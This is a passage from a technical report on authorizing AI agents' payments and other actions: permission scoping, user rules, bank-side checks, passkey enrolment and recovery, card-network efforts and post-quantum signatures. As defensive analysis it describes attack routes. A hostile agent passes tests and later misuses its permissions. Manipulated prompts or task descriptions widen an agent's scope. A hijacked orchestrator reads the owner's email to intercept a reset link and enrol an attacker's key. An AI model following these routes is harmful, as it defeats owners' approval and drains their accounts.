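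A test run shows only what the agent did on that occasion, so a hostile agent could behave well in the simulation and misuse the same permissions later. Honest agents may also need operations that a short test never triggers. The draft scope records only types of operation, such as making a payment, so the owner would still have to choose the payee and the maximum amount.

The draft scope also denies payments by default, and denials override permissions, so the owner of an invoice agent would apparently have to remove that denial manually. Nelson offers operators who trust their agent a guided mode that runs every stage automatically, including the approval. This saves time but removes the review that Nelson calls the moment of genuine human authorization.

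### Generating permissions from the task

Software can also predict the necessary permissions from the text of the task. Noyan tested this with 600 task descriptions, each labelled with the permissions it required from a list of 15. A small language model learned from 500 of them. Noyan then compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw six examples, on the remaining 100:

| Model | Tasks that received an unnecessary permission | Tasks that lacked a necessary one |
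|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Requiring the small model to be more confident before it granted a permission reduced excess access but left more tasks without a permission they needed. The share of tasks missing a permission was 27% at the strictest setting and 16% at the most lenient, where risk-weighted excess access was more than twice as high. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission and have a precision of at least 0.90. None of the 12 combinations of model and setting met this standard.

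Prediction still removed far more access than job roles did. Compared with granting everything, limiting agents to their department's usual permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access, and adding the small model raised this to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the model's benefit, because it also counts permissions that the model wrongly withheld.

Noyan assumes an honest orchestrator, so the experiment does not cover the invoice example, where the orchestrator is hostile. If an attacker can change the task description, the model will grant whatever the false description calls for. Surapani and colleagues warn of a related problem in systems where the agent's own model writes the scope, because a manipulated prompt could widen the limits meant to contain the agent. Even a correctly predicted permission would be too broad for the bank, because Noyan's permissions cover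 types of access, not particular recipients. AgentCap's check on where a payee's details came from could narrow such a permission.

### Rules that people write themselves

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that systems vary widely in who sets an agent's limits. In some, an AI model converts the user's instructions into the policy the system applies. Others apply the user's own rule directly. Some have no known means of enforcement and rely on the agent to comply.

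In Yan's experiment, the 35 people in the group that wrote such rules each set one for spending money, one for sending or publishing information, one for deleting things and one for reading private data. They chose "allow" for 10 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "ask" for the other 114, so about four-fifths of the rules decided nothing in advance.

The few firm rules did fairly well, blocking 31 of the 46 unnecessary actions they applied to, whereas people refused only a third of those they were asked about. This suggests that the weakness lay mostly in the postponed decisions, although the comparison is not a fair one, since people who choose "never" may be more cautious to begin with.

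Firm rules also need software that recognises which actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. With this sorting, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. A hostile tool server could supply descriptions written to deceive the model, but Yan did not test these.

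### More prompts or more exposure

Narrowing a scope always excludes some legitimate work. Noyan's strictest setting would have interrupted 27 of 100 ordinary tasks, and each interruption either stops the agent or produces a prompt. Tired people approve prompts carelessly, so the same harmful action can still happen under a narrow scope, with a human's approval. But a prompt at least gives someone a chance to refuse, while the uncapped permission for invoices could let 1.5 million euros leave the account without anyone being asked.

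The review by Surapani and colleagues puts all payments among the actions that need the owner's fresh approval, along with external messages, deletions and changes to permissions. Blackburn and colleagues, who designed ChainIT, disagree, arguing that confirming every transaction would make delegation meaningless. They would ask a person only when a payment falls outside the limits already approved.

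ChainIT's position is more convincing for routine invoices, provided that the payees are fixed and a ledger outside the agent's control enforces a limit on total spending. The owner can then decide in advance how much the company can afford to lose. Email and confidential files have no comparable total to cap, and one message can do all the damage, so the case for asking again before anything leaves the company is much stronger there.

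## Will executing endpoints check, and whom must they still trust?

A fixed payee or a spending cap protects the owner only if something refuses the payments that break it. If the bank also accepts an ordinary bearer token for the same transfer, a hijacked orchestrator can send the token without the signed approval. The bank, or a service it has good reason to trust, therefore has to check every route to the account.

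*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out requirements for such checks and states that they assume the agent can reach the account only through the permission it presents. If the agent also has the owner's password or an open browser session, the bank may verify a permission and still not know whether that permission governed the payment, because an agent using the owner's login looks like the owner. The bank could refuse such logins for agents, but it would first have to distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

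### What the bank needs before it can check

| What the bank needs | What it prevents | Where it exists today |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's public key, tied to the account | A relay signs with its own key | Websites that accept passkeys, mostly for signing in |
| One canonical form for payments | Two parties compute different digests for the same payment | Cryptocurrency wallets, and merchants that adopt AP2 |
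| A record of used approvals | One approval pays twice | Cryptocurrency wallets, which number their transactions |
| Revocation status | A cancelled permission still works | OAuth authorization servers, for the tokens they issue |
| A clock, and a limit on the age of stored data | The bank accepts an expired approval or relies on an old list of cancellations | Almost all servers have a clock, but each service must set the limit |

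The wallet program in the Bybit theft had most of the items on this list. It kept a record of the signers' keys, used a fixed transaction format and would not execute the same approval twice, but none of this protected against a screen that misled the signers.

European banks can already tie a customer's approval to a payee and an amount, but usually for payments the customer enters with the bank. Card systems can authenticate customers, protect card credentials and authorize individual transactions, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. But PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a customer authorized an agent to do. Mail services are further behind, as the postmark-mcp case showed.

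Reece requires the bank to refuse a payment if any of this information is missing or too old, and the age limit should be stricter when the stakes are higher. The bank must also check separately whether the agent may make payments at all and whether the person it acts for is entitled to use this account. If the bank checked only the first, an authorized agent could pay from a stranger's account.

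Reece allows the bank to mark an approval as used only when it accepts the action. If the bank did so on arrival, before checking the amount, a hostile relay could send the owner's genuine approval with a slightly altered payment. The bank would refuse the payment but still mark the approval as used. The owner would then have to approve again, and the bank's records would show only a correct refusal.

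### What must stay honest under each approach

Each approach moves trust away from the relays, but puts it somewhere else.

| Approach | Who checks | What must stay honest | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified relays | The client | The build system, the code's reviewers, the enclave's maker and the owner's machine | A harmful relay passes the check |
| Authorization service | The service or its gateway, and sometimes the bank | The service, its signing key and whoever writes the policy | The service permits payments nobody requested |
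| Capability tokens | The bank | The software that issues the first token and sets its limits | Relays receive a permission that is too broad or entirely false |
| Human signatures | The bank | The owner's device, the approval screen and whoever registers keys | The owner signs the wrong payment, or an impostor signs it |
| Public logs | The owner or a monitor, usually afterwards | The log's operator or its witnesses, and the monitor | A false authorization stays hidden |

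The labels on published schemes don't always match the rows. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographic record of what the user agreed to. The authorization server itself shows the user the proposed operation, records the answer and signs the record. That stops an outsider from forging consent, but a compromised server could sign consent that the user never gave. The framework also treats the language model as untrusted and the agent's software as trusted, so it doesn't cover a hijacked orchestrator.

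For the invoice, a human signature leaves the bank with the fewest outside parties to trust, and a small company can realistically protect a phone. None of the five approaches protects the owner from the bank, which can always move the money without an approval.

### Enrolling a key and replacing a lost one

To enrol a key, the owner first proves their identity by other means, such as an identity document or an existing login. The phone then creates the key pair and sends the public key to the bank, which stores it with the account. If an attacker controls enrolment, the attacker's signatures will pass every later check. The proofs for the Agent Step-Up gateway therefore assume that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey.

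Passkeys give banks a good starting point. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that they now cover billions of accounts. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports data from the password manager Dashlane showing growing but still limited use. Each passkey belongs to one service, so an owner who wants to approve payments, emails and file deletions must enrol separately with the bank, the mail provider and the storage service, unless all three accept a credential from an outside issuer.

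If the private key exists only on a lost phone, nobody can restore it and the bank has to enrol a new one. Many people avoid this by letting Apple, Google or a password manager copy their passkeys to other devices. The bank then also depends on the security of the customer's account with that provider.

Recovery by email is especially risky for people who use agents, because many agents read their owner's mail. If the bank sends a reset link to an inbox that the orchestrator can open, a hijacked orchestrator can request a reset and enrol a key that the attacker controls. The bank would then accept fraudulent payments because their signatures are valid, even though it has no proof that the owner asked for the new key.

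The same problem affects approvals. Okta, which sells identity services, lets people confirm agents' actions by push notification or email and says the model can't manipulate these channels. For email, this is true only if the agent has no access to the owner's mailbox.

Several precautions reduce the risk. npm's 72-hour publishing freeze after a change of email address gives the real maintainer time to object. An owner can also enrol a spare key in advance, store it away from the agent's machine, and use it to approve a replacement key without any email. A bank that requires a branch visit is harder to deceive, but an owner who loses a phone abroad might be unable to approve payments for days.

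In Schrock's EP protocol, organisations must also protect the signed list that links approvers to their keys. If a finance director approves payments with a key on that list, an administrator who can replace the key when it is lost must be as hard to impersonate as the director.

### When the chain crosses organisations

Suppose a company hires an outside firm whose agent pays its bills. The company, the firm and the bank each have their own identity system, and the bank receives a permission that starts with a key it has never seen. Reece distinguishes obtaining the company's public key from confirming that the key belongs to the real company and not to someone using its name. The first is a technical problem that a shared directory can solve. The second requires someone to identify the company at the outset, a step no protocol can remove.

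The bank needs to take that step only once for each company. If the company later changes its key, it can sign the new key with the old one and add the change to a history that the bank can check. First contact is still the most attractive moment for an impostor, and Reece suggests that a bank require stronger proof of identity for more serious actions.

If the bank asked the company's server to confirm each payment, payments would depend on that server, and the company would learn everywhere its agent uses the permission. Reece therefore wants the bank to decide from the permission itself and recent local copies of keys and cancellations. Reece knows of no widely deployed mechanism that lets a bank do this for a chain of agents from another organisation, with working cancellation and a combined audit trail.

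A requirement for human approval is even harder to enforce when work passes to an outside firm. The company may want a person to approve every payment above 1,000 euros, even when the outside firm's agent passes the job to another agent. Reece requires the permission to contain this rule, so that later agents can tighten it but not remove it. A bank that doesn't recognise the rule must refuse the payment.

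The developers of two separate systems, Schrock's EP and Arun Thallapelly's OASNT, told Reece that their systems can't yet carry the approval rule through the chain of permissions. In OASNT, this is because each receiving service keeps the rule in its own settings. Reece concludes that current permission formats are probably at fault, since two quite different systems have the same gap. Reece also has an implementation of all ten requirements in the document, but has published no details of it.

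The gap matters less if the bank has a strict rule of its own. A bank that always asks for the owner's signature above 1,000 euros doesn't need a relay to pass that rule on. The company is exposed when it wants more protection than the bank normally requires.

### Adoption by December 2026

Agents already make purchases. Shikiar reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay supports purchases in travel, retail and financial planning, and that Visa's agent transactions moved from pilots to deployment within a year. Shikiar still considers it unresolved how anyone in such a transaction confirms the agent's authority. The FIDO Alliance has an interest in stressing this gap because it is writing standards to fill it, but the card industry's own work also suggests that the gap exists.

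| Effort | Status | What it would give the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Published; a FIDO group is developing them further | A signed statement of what the customer authorized |
| EMVCo's Intent Services | Draft framework from September | A shared record of what the customer authorized |
| Know-Your-Agent | Joint initiative announced in September | A common way to recognise trusted agents |

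Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that handles payments, which makes the two networks more likely to adopt the same format. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to work alongside AP2. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so its presence in a standards group is not evidence that it is used.

EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, asked for comments until 30 September on a draft that focuses on cases such as recurring purchases and total budgets. The draft proposes that payment companies register and retrieve the customer's authorization through a shared service. This service could supply the running total needed to enforce a budget, but the companies would then have to trust whoever keeps that total.

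Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working on Know-Your-Agent together, and each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Recognising an agent helps a network reject impostors but doesn't show whether a customer wanted a particular purchase. A hijacked agent could also remain on the trusted list.

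Identity providers have been slower to adopt tokens that relays can narrow. According to Okta, no major provider natively supports macaroons or Biscuit. Okta instead keeps the changing permissions in its own authorization service, so it can narrow them at each step without a new token format. That is easier to introduce in a company that already uses Okta, but the bank would have to trust the central service's decisions. In guidance quoted by Okta, the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, praises agents' ability to pass tasks to other agents but warns that problems "multiply exponentially" when they do so repeatedly.

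In the broadest assessment, Surapani and colleagues looked for systems in which a person can trace an agent's important actions to an authorization, keep those actions within limits and contest them afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably support all three from end to end.

### Which drafts have official backing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards these schemes use. When one of its working groups adopts a draft, the file name begins with "draft-ietf", whereas an individual draft has its author's name in place of "ietf". Reece's draft lists a working group on its front page, but its file name shows that the group has not adopted it.

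| Status | Documents |
|---|---|
| Published standards | OAuth token exchange, rich authorization requests, DPoP and SCITT |
| Adopted drafts | Transaction tokens, and the identity assertion grant behind MCP's extension for company sign-in |
| Individual drafts | Schrock's EP receipts, Nelson's delegation receipts, Reece's requirements and the framework by Liu, Zhu and colleagues |

The adopted work mostly covers the identity of users and programs and the exchange of tokens between services. Evidence that a person approved an exact action appears mainly in the individual drafts. For example, the framework by Liu, Zhu and colleagues has five components, and only the one that authenticates the agent is a working group document. The other four, which cover the user's identity, the policy, the evidence of consent and the chain of agents, are individual proposals. A bank that built its checks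 on these proposals today might have to rebuild the checks if the proposals changed or expired.

### Replacing signature algorithms

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) names no algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

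If a weakness in a signature algorithm let someone work out a private key from its public key, that person could approve payments without the owner's phone. Services that depend on signatures therefore need to be able to replace the algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability as the real measure of readiness, more than confidence in any one algorithm.

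Engineers disagree about which signatures are at risk. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from US National Security Agency advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which most passkeys use, are probably broken or weaker than expected. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Both agree that the move to those alternatives should speed up.

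Adding a new algorithm is not enough, because, as Valsorda points out, authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key remains trusted. If the bank accepted the owner's new key but still trusted the old one, a forger could use the old one.

Products with post-quantum key exchange, which protects connections, are already shipping, but post-quantum signatures lag behind, according to Ivezic (2026) in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. Belfiore (2026), in *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques*, reports that the password manager 1Password now supports passkeys that use ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum signature. Websites must also accept these passkeys. Yubico's *PQC Beta Program* shows that post-quantum support in its hardware keys is still being tested. Thiers (2026), in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era*, says the move to post-quantum cryptography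 also affects device attestation, certificates, secure channels and the hardware itself.

Among the agent schemes, Biscuit labels the algorithm behind each signature, so its format can accommodate a new algorithm. Reece asks designers to consider whether signatures will stay unforgeable for as long as auditors need them, but doesn't choose an algorithm. Basic macaroons are in a better position because their tags use HMAC, which isn't one of the public-key methods that NIST's post-quantum standards replace.

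Longer signatures are also a problem for tokens that grow at each step. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes up 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312 bytes. A Biscuit token with a first block and five delegations would need six of each, or about 22 kilobytes, whereas Prakash's whole token with five delegations was at most 2.4 kilobytes. Many web servers reject 22-kilobyte request headers by default, so the token might have to go in the body of the request.

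Owners would also have to enrol new keys. Normally the old key can sign the new one, as Reece describes for companies. But if someone can already forge the old key's signatures, a signature from it proves nothing, and the bank has to identify the owner from scratch.
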